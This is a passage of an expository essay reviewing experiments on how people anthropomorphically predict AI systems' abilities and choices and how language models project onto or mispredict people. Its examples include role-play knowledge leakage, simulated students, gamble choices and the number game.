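People can wrongly assume that an AI system struggles with the same mathematics problems as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test. In August 2023 they gave the problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Later that year they measured what share of adults got each problem wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92 per cent. ChatGPT got 82 per cent right, more than the average adult, but it failed about one in five whether the problems were easy or hard for people.

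Another 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems. Their estimates fell from about 90 per cent on the easiest to 65 per cent on the hardest. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of people who failed a problem, the estimates fell by 3.2 points, when they should hardly have changed. A separate group of 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, and theirs fell by about 6.7 points for the same rise.

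People seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a very good human student, rather than projecting human difficulty onto it only half as strongly as onto a person. People who think highly of anyone's ability should expect hard problems to make less difference, so Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the person they were judging. These participants' estimates fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as the drop for ChatGPT.

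People also learned from ChatGPT's answers as they would from a student's. Seeing it solve a hard problem raised their expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one, and seeing it fail an easy problem lowered them more than seeing it fail a hard one. A student who can't add probably can't solve equations either, but for this version of ChatGPT, failing an easy problem was not a sign of wider weakness.

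Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that relying on human performance "could be entirely rational" when people know so little about how an AI system works. Assuming a single underlying ability lets people learn a lot from a few answers. Someone who tracked each kind of task separately would avoid a false assumption but learn more slowly.

### A name, a logo and a black box

If people project because they lack information, they should stop once they have enough. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78 per cent of the grade-school set and 23 per cent of the high-school set, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. Participants chose a person or the AI to solve each of 60 problems, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they chose who would solve 10 new problems from each set.

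The best plan was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI. Someone who believes in a single scale of ability will expect an AI that is better than people at high-school mathematics to be better at grade-school mathematics too, so they will tend to use it for both.

For 59 participants, the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, and it typed out its example answers as if composing them. The other 58 read about a "black box" in wording that avoided any comparison with a person. In the Morgan group, 34 per cent used the AI for both sets, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. Fifty-five per cent of the Morgan group chose the best plan, compared with 73 per cent of the black-box group.

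The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI overall, which could alone have discouraged them from using it for everything. But the difference was still about 20 percentage points after Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for people's initial expectations. In an earlier sample of 309, people also used the black box less often for both sets, but they didn't choose the best plan more often. Many of them seem to have misjudged which set was harder for people, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the sets by school level in the later sample.

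The mistake had only a small effect, since using the AI for everything would solve about 13.2 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 under the best plan. More notably, a third of the Morgan group still made it after 60 chances to learn. The two descriptions differed in name, logo, typing and wording, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

### Car seats and baby food

People can also reject an effective AI system because they assume it judges the similarity of two texts as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to one of a set of human-checked answers. The answers are sound, but Dewey sometimes gives the answer to a different question.

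If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on the best brand of baby food are both useless. A human adviser might plausibly misunderstand the question and give the installation advice, but recommending baby food would make one doubt that they were listening. The AI system Dewey doesn't judge similarity as people do, so an answer that seems strangely unrelated to the question doesn't necessarily mean that its other answers are poor.

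Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given, and half saw stranger ones. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally unhelpful. Confidence in Dewey fell 80 per cent more among participants who saw the strange answers. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39 per cent of this group chose Dewey, compared with 49 per cent of the others.

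Over the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group (about six people) and 3.3 per cent of the second (about 15) used Dewey. These numbers are small, so the choice of link is better evidence. The participants' reaction may also have been sensible, because they didn't know how Dewey worked and in many systems a bizarre answer would be a sign of wider problems.

### From one answer to the next

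In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one AI answer to another, across 79 kinds of task including law, literature and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

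For most random pairs of questions, seeing how one was answered didn't change people's estimates for the other. People revised their estimates when both questions seemed to require the same knowledge, as with chemistry and metabolism, and more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. The pattern was regular enough for a small language model to predict fairly well when people would revise their estimates.

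Language models can fail at a task even when their success at a similar one leads people to expect otherwise. Meta's Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that people generalised quite well from a person's answers and much worse from a language model's.

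A more capable model can do more damage if users overestimate it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics and get more wrong answers than with the first.

To test this on real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well they met people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, scored best if people relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. It scored worst if they relied on a model only when they were at least 99 per cent sure it was right, a threshold that suits tasks where errors are very serious. This reversal is weak evidence because all eight scores at the stricter threshold lay between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from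 0 to 1, and the scores came from a statistical model of people's expectations, not from people judging each model.

### Expecting something different from a person

Other studies have found that people expect AI systems to differ from them. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions in sets of 12. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Those who got no feedback expected the other person to beat them by 0.8 questions on average, and the AI by 3.0. Participants' estimates for the AI also followed their own scores less closely than their estimates for another person did. Kelly and colleagues conclude that people distinguish too sharply between AI and themselves.

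In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the number game in groups of three in April 2024, first against other students and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the chatbots, and the number who chose zero rose from three to 11. Six of the 11 said the chatbots would be able to reason their way to zero, and four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

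Both chatbots had chosen 50. The students' mistake did not hurt their chances of winning, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. For example, a student who chose zero would face a target of 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. The students also had more practice by the time they played the chatbots. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which this version of the game against people had come first, the average difference fell from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

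These students expected chatbots to play differently from people, while the participants of He and colleagues gave almost the same prediction for both. One likely reason is that most of He and colleagues' participants did not see why a low number was a good choice. They chose 51 on average, compared with the students' 29. Someone who hasn't noticed the reasoning that leads towards zero has no cause to expect a chatbot to follow it. Students who had reasoned best in a simpler version of the game were also more likely than others to choose zero against the chatbots. They may have expected the chatbots, but not other students, to think as they did, which would be self-projection without anthropomorphic projection.

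The trivia and mathematics results are also compatible because people can believe that an AI system is more able than they are and still expect its abilities to follow a human pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants gave ChatGPT an average chance of 80 per cent of solving a mathematics problem, compared with 64 per cent for a person, but still expected it to struggle where people struggle. Knowing that a machine is good at mathematics raises people's estimates of its performance but doesn't tell them which problems it will fail.

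People may have a stereotype of AI as knowledgeable and logical, and use it to judge how much an AI system knows. The trivia participants expected the AI's scores to be more alike across art history, video games, cities and mathematics than a person's. People have no such stereotype about how many tokens a chatbot will give to a stranger, so they base that prediction on what they would do themselves. Ames found a similar division in judgments of other people, who were stereotyped when participants did not project onto them. But the AI studies differed in their participants, models and questions. A direct test would have the same people predict both an AI system's abilities and its preferences.

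People may project too little of their own capacity for feeling onto AI systems. In a 2007 survey, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people credited a sociable robot with some ability to think and plan but almost none to feel. This resembles what de Waal called anthropodenial in judgments of animals. The survey can't show whether people are mistaken, because there is no agreed way to establish what an AI system feels, if anything.

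### The gap and the slope

All the models in these experiments are several generations older than those in use at the end of 2026. Today's best models make few errors in school mathematics, so the mismatch that Dreyfuss and Raux measured there has mostly disappeared. They had warned that their figures described one old model, and that their point was about how people form expectations.

The size of the gap varied widely even among models of the same period. He and colleagues also tested three other models on their problems.

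| | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 31 | 89 | 0 |
| Tokens wagered, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 | 21 | 100 | 32 |
| Rate of cooperation | 57% | 51% | 10% | 93% | 0% | 50% |
| Choice in the number game | 51 | 49 | 24 | 34 | 22 | 33 |

People predicted that the chatbot would give away 32 tokens, which was almost exactly right for GPT-4o mini but 57 tokens too low for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The low accuracy scores therefore measure how well people's expectations matched GPT-4o's behaviour, and a new model could raise or lower the scores even if those expectations stayed the same. He and colleagues accept that future models may behave more as people expect.

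The slope doesn't depend on the model in this way, because it is calculated by comparing participants with one another, without using the chatbot's choices. If GPT-4o had given away every token, generous participants would still have predicted larger gifts than stingy ones. He and colleagues therefore expect self-projection to persist as models change, as long as people with different tastes are predicting the same answer. It could still weaken if chatbots became known for certain habits, because people could then base their predictions on those habits as well as on their own choices.

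Many newer assistants adapt to their users, so people with different tastes are no longer predicting the same answer. The actual similarity *c* then rises above zero, which justifies some self-projection. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) reports that people who had helped design an AI agent to represent their preferences tended to agree strongly that it did so. One participant was pleased with how the agent had captured their view, although an independent check found that it matched their stated opinion poorly. The paper warns against treating such a check as a measure of the agent's "real" alignment, since people may judge an agent by how they would like others to see them. To find out whether users of such agents project too much, researchers would have to compare how closely the agent's choices follow the user's with how closely the user expects them to.

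## How language models predict people

Language models have an advantage over people trying to predict chatbots, because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing by the people they predict, much of it about what people think and do. They still mispredict people, and these mistakes matter more as companies and researchers use models to tutor students, stand in for survey respondents and speak for characters in games.

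Suppose a tutoring program uses a model to predict whether a pupil, Priya, will solve the next equation. The model predicts that she will, but she doesn't. The error is projection if the model predicted success because it would have solved the equation itself. It is a borrowed belief if the model learned to overestimate pupils from teachers' writing. It is a leak if the program put the answer in the model's input and the model didn't account for the fact that Priya couldn't see it.

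Researchers can tell projection, borrowed beliefs and leaked information apart by changing one thing at a time. If the model is projecting, its predictions about people should follow its own choices, so a model that chooses differently should also predict differently. If it has borrowed a belief, it should repeat the mistakes people make about each other, even where its own choice would be different. If information is leaking, changing that information should change the prediction, and removing it should end the error.

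Projection and borrowed beliefs are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a model's own choices also come from human writing. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models copy documented human behaviour even when the text describes it as a bias. A model's choices may therefore match its predictions about people because both came from the same text, so the match alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

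### Characters who know too much

The clearest evidence that a model's own knowledge leaks into its portrayal of others comes from role-play. In a scene from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. The model playing the character is given the Spanish sentence and a record of the languages the character knows. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character should say that it didn't understand, but one model, Gemma-4-31B, had it talk about a mirror in the warehouse.

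A character might mention a warehouse by chance, so Zhang gave each of the 480 scenes a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. The leak is the share of replies that name the scene's own object or place, minus the share that name the twin's. It is zero if the secret doesn't affect the replies, because chance mentions cancel out, and 100 points if every reply reveals the secret.

Across 11 open-weight models, the leak was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for English speech that the record marked as inaudible to the character. The models also leaked actions the character couldn't see and private messages it couldn't read.

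Zhang separately asked the models, out of character, whether the character could understand the foreign speech. Ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87 per cent of scenes, but the leak in the scenes where models answered correctly was still 68 points. Mistakes about what the character knows therefore can't explain most of it. In some replies, the character even claimed not to understand the speech but still revealed the secret. One character complained of not understanding a word and then mentioned the parking lot.

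The leak also affected what characters did. Four of the models chose which of two places a character would search. When Zhang changed the hidden fact from one place to the other, the models chose the new place 49 to 63 percentage points more often. This change removes a pull towards one place and adds one towards the other, so knowing the secret moved the choice by roughly half that, 25 to 31 points. Adults in the violin task and its successors showed a bias of 5 to 12 points, though they were predicting what a character would do, while the models were speaking as the character.

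Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked information the character wasn't allowed to know. In the main tests, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 less than 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. These models used the information in about 99 per cent of replies when the character was allowed to know it, so their low leakage wasn't just a result of refusing to answer. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked 26 points of foreign speech at its lowest reasoning setting but only 3 at a high one. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked more than 70 points.

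Whether a model leaked unheard speech sometimes depended on details of the prompt that should make no difference. In one set of prompts, Gemma-4-31B's leak rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, and in a second set of scenes it rose from 0 to 96. Testing only the first layout would have missed this leak. A different description of the character raised Qwen3.8-27B's leak from 9 to 68 points. Several such changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from about 0 to 13, but hardly affected the other four proprietary models.

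Zhang suggests that the models learned this from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters fail to notice. Zhang's evidence is that models leaked nearly as much when asked to write the line as the scene's author. But a model might treat the two instructions as the same task, so the result doesn't show where the habit came from. If Zhang is right, human writing caused the error by teaching models a way of telling stories, not a mistaken belief about people.

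A programmer can withhold an answer from a model, whereas people can't unlearn one they already know. Zhang replaced each event the character couldn't perceive with what the character could still observe, such as someone appearing to put something away. This cut the average leak in the open-weight models from 61 points to zero, and the characters could still talk about everything they were allowed to know. Telling the models that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered the leak by only about 20 points. Asking them to list what the character perceives before answering cut it by about two-thirds, but some models included the secret in the list.

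### Simulated students

Zhang's remedy works when a game records what each character can perceive. A tutor has no such record of what a student knows, and a programmer can't delete a model's knowledge of chemistry as they would delete a sentence.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could predict beginners. It used recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems while working with a tutoring program, 630 steps in all. The students got about 36 per cent of the steps right. Given only the student's last remark, the model estimated the chance of success at 69 per cent on average. When it also had the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, its estimate rose to 83 per cent.

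The extra information hardly helped the model tell which steps would go wrong. Across pairs of one step that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, the model gave the first a higher chance of being correct 53 per cent of the time with little context and 57 per cent with more, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The size of the overestimate depended heavily on the form of the question. When Borchers and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead of a probability, GPT-4.1 predicted success on 42 per cent of steps with little context, which was only 6 points too high, and on 56 per cent with more context.

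The model also wrote poor imitations of students thinking aloud. After a student said only "Two atoms", it produced an orderly solution to the whole problem. Borchers and colleagues blame training text such as textbooks, which contain finished solutions and leave out the hesitation and mistakes. They compare the result to experts' habit of overlooking what beginners find hard.

GPT-4.1 might also have overestimated the students because it projected its own skill onto them. Its overestimates were largest when it had the fuller context, which would have helped it solve the problem. But a much smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, overestimated the students' chances even more, by 45 and 55 points, although it is presumably worse at chemistry. If models were projecting their own ability, the weaker one should have given the students lower chances. A better test would measure how well each model solves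 the steps itself and check whether it overestimates students most on the steps it solves best. It would also need more than ten students and a comparison with human tutors, since experts make the same kind of mistake.

### Choices between gambles

Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 40 per cent chance of $15. The gamble is worth $6 on average (0.4 × 15), which economists call its expected value. A person who always maximised expected value would take the gamble, but many people prefer the certain $5.

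Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated with that option at only 0.48. The predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61.

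GPT-4o's own choices were almost as rational as its predictions of people's choices. When the researchers told it to choose for itself, its choices correlated with expected value at 0.90. This similarity looks like projection, but this task alone can't show whether GPT-4o modelled people on itself or had learned a mistaken idea of them.

A second task helps to separate the two. In a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, people saw 47 choices that someone else had made between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each showed a liking for one particular sweet. Someone who takes that sweet when they could have had two others must like it a lot, whereas taking it when there is no alternative reveals nothing. People's rankings were almost identical to those of an ideal reasoner who assumes that others choose rationally. So people interpret others' choices as rational even though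 their own choices often depart from expected value.

Liu and colleagues gave the same 47 choices to language models. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human one, so the model interpreted choices much as people do. This favours the view that the model learned its belief about people's rationality from human writing, which presumably reflects people's own assumption that others are more rational than they really are.

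The strongest evidence for this comes from a harder version of the task, in which people chose between sets of electric shocks. People's rankings differed more from the ideal reasoner's in this version, and so did GPT-4o's. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking and at most 0.74 with those of the rational models. If GPT-4o had only been projecting its own rationality, its ranking should have been closer to the rational models' than to people's.

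Another result counts against simple projection. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose between the same gambles. It predicted less rational choices than it had for people, and these were closer to what people had actually chosen. The model could therefore set aside its own way of choosing when predicting monkeys' choices, but it didn't do so enough for people.

Still, nobody has asked people to predict others' choices on these particular gambles. Earlier research by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people expect others to judge gambles more by their average payoff than they do themselves, so people err in the same direction as the models, though perhaps not nearly as far. If human predictions correlated at 0.6 with expected value, a belief borrowed from people would explain only part of the model's 0.94 correlation.

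The rest might come from the model using its own calculations to predict people. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and expected value was only 0.28. With it, the model first works out that the gamble is worth $6 and then bases its prediction on text that includes this calculation, which the person in the experiment may never have done. One could test this by giving the model the expected values without letting it reason, and checking whether its predictions become as rational as they are with reasoning.

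### Guessing what others will guess

In the number game, the player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins, so each player's guess depends on what they expect the others to guess.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play 16 versions of the game against groups like those in earlier experiments with people. They concluded that models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports guesses of around 18 for models and 37 for people. If people average 37, the winning number is about 25, so the models' guesses would be about 7 too low and the average person's about 12 too high. A model can therefore overestimate how sophisticated people are and still predict their guesses better than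 the average person does.

However, none of the five models identified that zero can never lose when there are only two players, so they weren't simply assuming perfect play. The lower number always wins in that case, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to it. People often miss this too. In an earlier experiment, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of people at conferences on decision-making chose zero.

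Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had each of 28 models play the same game against humans, other AI models and AI models "like you". Seven models, mostly older or smaller, did not consistently distinguish between humans and AI. For the other 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI.

A model that predicted everyone would play as it does would have made the same guess each time, so the varied guesses are evidence against simple projection. The models seem to represent human players separately from themselves. Barak and Costa-Gomes found that people also choose lower numbers against chatbots, so the models may have learned this distinction from people.

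Kim concludes that these models rank themselves above other AI models in rationality, and other AI models above humans. Kim also calls the ability to adjust to different opponents self-awareness. The models clearly rank humans below AI, although Kim selected these 21 partly because they did. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AI models is a difference of only one or two points in the average guess, which has a simpler explanation. Players who know that their opponents think exactly as they do can expect everyone to choose the same number, which must be zero because no other number equals two-thirds of itself.

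It is also unclear whether a guess of 20 underestimates or overestimates people, because average guesses differ between groups. The Americans whom He and colleagues recruited online averaged 51, which would make 34 the winning number. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment averaged 29, which would make 20 very close to the winning number. A model that has learned about this game from academic papers may have learned mostly how students play it.

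In another game, some models erred in the opposite direction. Two players each ask for a sum from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If I expect you to ask for 20, I should ask for 19, but if you have thought of that too, I should ask for 18. People typically ask for 17. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reports that models stopped two steps earlier, at 19. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) tested six models on three games, including this one and the number game. The three standard models generally reasoned less deeply than people, while the three trained to reason before answering often reasoned more deeply.

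Projection would produce a link between a model's own depth of reasoning and what it expects of others. But these games can't show such a link, because a single number reflects both how well a player reasons and what that player expects. A model that asks for 19 may expect its opponent to reason very little, or may not have considered the opponent at all. Researchers would need to ask each model what it expects the others to choose, as He and colleagues did with people.

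Teo (2026) proposes in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models reproduce textbook solutions in well-known games, whereas people have to work out an answer with limited time and memory. If so, models should play differently when the game is unfamiliar or its description is reworded. Kim's results don't fit the simplest version of this idea, since the textbook solution is zero and most models guessed about 20 when playing against humans. But textbooks also report what people usually choose, and a model could reproduce that too.

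Teo's other paper tested whether models learn from how others play. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much to put into a shared pot. People start by giving about half of what they have and give less as the rounds go by. Groups of Qwen 2.5 models kept giving the same amount or gave more, even in the round they had been told was the last. Models like these would misjudge people in later rounds even if they guessed the first round well. These models are old and small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so newer ones may do better.

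*Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament that matched language models against people at Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. No division is best against every opponent, so players have to anticipate how others will divide their forces. The more than 200 people who took part did better than the strategies that popular language models submitted.

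In the other test, *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) entered 20 models in the number game against recorded human players. The best models won 17 per cent of their sessions, which may be no worse than average, since the average player in a group of six would also win about 17 per cent. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, won 17 per cent, while the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol won 8 and 10 per cent. This would fit the idea that better reasoners overestimate how much people reason, but Claude Opus 5 is also a newer model and won 16 per cent.

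### Assigned opinions

An early study found something like the false consensus effect in language models. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave four models the four stories that Ross and colleagues had used in 1977. Each model played 40 invented students and estimated how many people would make a particular choice. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate was when the student had made that choice rather than the opposite one.

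| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral | People in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0 | 20 | 11 | 1 | 22 |
| Supermarket film | 8 | 26 | 1 | 41 | 18 |
| Speeding fine | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 20 |
| Referendum | 20 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 9 |

The average gap was about 11 points for the models and 17 for people. Choi and colleagues report the 17-point average as people's gap in the referendum story, so they understate how much larger the gaps were for GPT-4 and Llama 2 than for people in that story.

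These gaps don't show that the models projected their own opinions, because Choi and colleagues told each model which option its student had picked. They did this because most of the models, when free to choose, made the same choice nearly every time, which left no second group to compare. In a footnote, they report that the effect also appeared in the free choices that did vary, but those were few.

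A model that plays the student well should treat the choice assigned in its input as evidence about what others would choose, as the Bayesian defence of projection allows. That defence can justify a gap of 33 points, and nearly all the gaps in the table are smaller. The models may have produced these gaps because they had learned how people reason, including the sound part of that reasoning.

Choi and colleagues also reversed the gaps by adding an argument for the option the student had not picked. In the supermarket story, Claude 3 Opus's gap went from plus 26 to minus 30 points, and Mixtral's from plus 41 to minus 33. The estimates seem to have depended on which option the input favoured.

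The study does contain one hint of projection, from two stories in which the models' free choices differed. GPT-4 and Llama 2 always agreed to appear in the film, while Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral always refused. Averaged over both assigned choices, the first pair's estimate of the share of people who would agree was about 11 percentage points higher than the second pair's. In the referendum story, the two models that leaned towards the first side estimated support for it about 8 points higher than the other two did. But with only four models, chance would produce this pattern in both stories one time in four. Comparing dozens of current models in the same way would test projection much better than assigning choices.

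Any account of egocentric projection in language models has to say what a model's self is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that models strongly associate their own names with good words, as people do. The preference followed whatever name the researchers gave them. GPT-4o had no reliable preference when used through a programming interface that didn't tell it which model it was, but it favoured GPT when told it was GPT and Gemini when told it was Google's Gemini. The result suggests that a few words in the input can change what a model treats as itself, although liking one's own name is different from expecting others to share one's views.

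Choi and colleagues suspect that models learned the false consensus effect from human text. Models also show other egocentric biases, though more weakly than people do. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents running the same Llama model shared the results of risky decisions. Like people, the agents took more credit for successes than blame for failures, but the difference was less than half as large as in people (0.03 compared with 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1).

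### What training changes

The best evidence for projection comes from comparing two versions of the same model. Developers first train a base model to continue human text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and answer as a helpful assistant. Both versions learned from the same human writing, but the second also developed its own way of answering. If models project, this further training should make their predictions about people worse.

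*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and assistant versions of seven open-weight models at predicting what a person would say next in a conversation. The base models assigned human replies about the same probability as their own, while the assistant versions assigned their own replies a high probability and human replies a much lower one. The messages the assistant versions wrote for the person were also less varied and sounded more like an assistant.

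Training that changed how the models talk also changed how they expected people to talk, in the same direction. This fits projection better than a belief borrowed from people, because people don't generally suppose that others talk like chatbots. But the finding concerns wording, not knowledge or choices. The prompts may also explain some of the difference, because the assistant versions were told to simulate the user, while the base models just continued the conversation. Kang and colleagues got the best results by having a base model write several possible replies and an assistant model choose one.

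Further training on data about people can also improve predictions. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a Llama model, on psychology experiments. Huang and colleagues tested it and 19 other models on nine tasks, including economic games and personality questionnaires, and compared the average and spread of each model's predictions with those of real answers.

| Model | Spread, as a share of the human spread | Distance from the human average, in standard deviations |
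|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Centaur | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human average. In the error model, a centre shift of 0.26 adds only about 0.07 to the error, compared with an error of 1.00 for someone who knows only the exact average. On these tasks, the best general models estimate the human average fairly well. They are worse at reproducing how much people differ, which Centaur does much better.

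The narrow spread is a fault when a model stands in for a whole population, because a researcher who surveyed 1,000 simulated people would find too few with unusual answers. But it isn't necessarily a fault when the model predicts individuals. The best prediction in the error model is *cx*, which has a spread of *c*, so predictions should vary less than people do unless the predictor has perfect information. This may be why Claude Opus 5 ranked first of the 20 at predicting individuals, while Centaur ranked 18th at that but second at matching whole populations.

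Predicting individuals remains difficult. Even when given all of a person's other answers to a 50-question personality test, the best model predicted the remaining answer exactly only 49 per cent of the time.

Huang and colleagues also trained two general models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour. The training improved their match to whole populations by 46 to 63 per cent and their predictions about individuals by 4 to 12 per cent. Teo cites work by Akaash Kolluri and colleagues in which training on past social-science experiments brought a model's answers 36 per cent closer to the human distribution than before, and 15 per cent closer than GPT-4o's. According to Liu and colleagues, Binz and Eric Schulz trained a model on the same collection of gambles that GPT-4o had misjudged, which then predicted people's choices about as well as models built for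 that purpose.

These results count against the stronger claim in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models designed to predict the next word inherently lack whatever makes people depart from textbook play. Models can learn these departures from enough training examples. It is uncertain how far this learning carries over. Huang and colleagues tested their models on people outside the training data, but mostly with the same games and personality test, so the models may have learned how people behave in those tasks without becoming much better at predicting people elsewhere.

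## The argument that modelling others through oneself must mislead

Experiments have found egocentric errors in some predictions and not in others. A more general argument holds that they are unavoidable once two minds are different enough. It has three premises:

1. The predictor relies on its self-model.
2. The target differs from the predictor in ways that matter to the prediction.
3. The predictor cannot detect those differences or correct for them.

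The argument concludes that the predictor's errors will lean consistently towards itself.

This doesn't quite follow. Nadia's colleagues prefer 21 °C on average and the residents of the retirement home prefer 23, but Nadia also prefers 23. If she relied entirely on her own taste, she would be right about the residents on average, although they differ from her colleagues. If she gave her own taste and her colleagues' average equal weight, she would guess 22, which is too low because it is further from her own preference.

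The error model shows why. If a predictor's position is *x* from the average of their own group, the target's is on average *d* + *cx* from it, and the prediction is *wx*. The average error is therefore

(*w* − *c*)*x* − *d*.

The first term is the pull towards the predictor's own position, and the second is the pull towards the predictor's group. The two pulls can add up or cancel out. An error can also point away from both, as when the swimming coach decided that a pupil who couldn't form mental images was unmotivated. So even if all three premises are true, they guarantee an egocentric error only if the predictor's own position is also a bad guide to the target's.

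### Whether predictors consult themselves

A language model doesn't have to use itself as a guide to predict people, because it has learned from a vast number of human records. GPT-4o's judgments about choices between electric shocks suggest that it had learned how people think about each other.

A defender of the argument can reply that a model sometimes lacks relevant records, either because it has seen little text by or about a certain group or because the situation is new. It may then fall back on its own way of doing things, as the assistant models did when they expected people to write like assistants. But it could also fall back on what it knows about other people. Its error would then not be egocentric, as when it predicts that a herder in Mongolia will answer like an American student.

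A model also may not describe itself and others in the same way. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compared the probabilities a language model assigned to "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today" at successive stages of training. After the first stage, the sentence about itself was slightly more probable, by 0.15 in average log probability. After training on example answers, the sentence about the other person was more probable by 0.36, and after later stages by about 0.2. If the model applied its description of itself to other people, the two probabilities should have risen or fallen together. The change may reflect the example answers, but it means that a model trained to deny having feelings need not deny that people have them.

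The first premise is more secure when people predict AI systems, because most people know little about how these systems behave. In *niceness is unnatural*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares finds it plausible that people model others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves. Like Humphrey, he thinks evolution could have favoured this because a person's neighbours are also human. But the people who predicted GPT-4o's choices seem to have relied mainly on what people in general would do, and only partly on their own choices. People also stereotype AI as knowledgeable. The premise therefore fits human predictors better if "itself" includes the predictor's own kind.

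### Two machines that never tire

Two hypothetical machines that feel neither pain nor fatigue have to predict how many crates Ines, a warehouse worker, will move in each hour of her shift. She moves 100 in the first hour and 70 in the eighth. One machine predicts only by introspection, working out what it would do in her place. The other uses only records of how workers have behaved.

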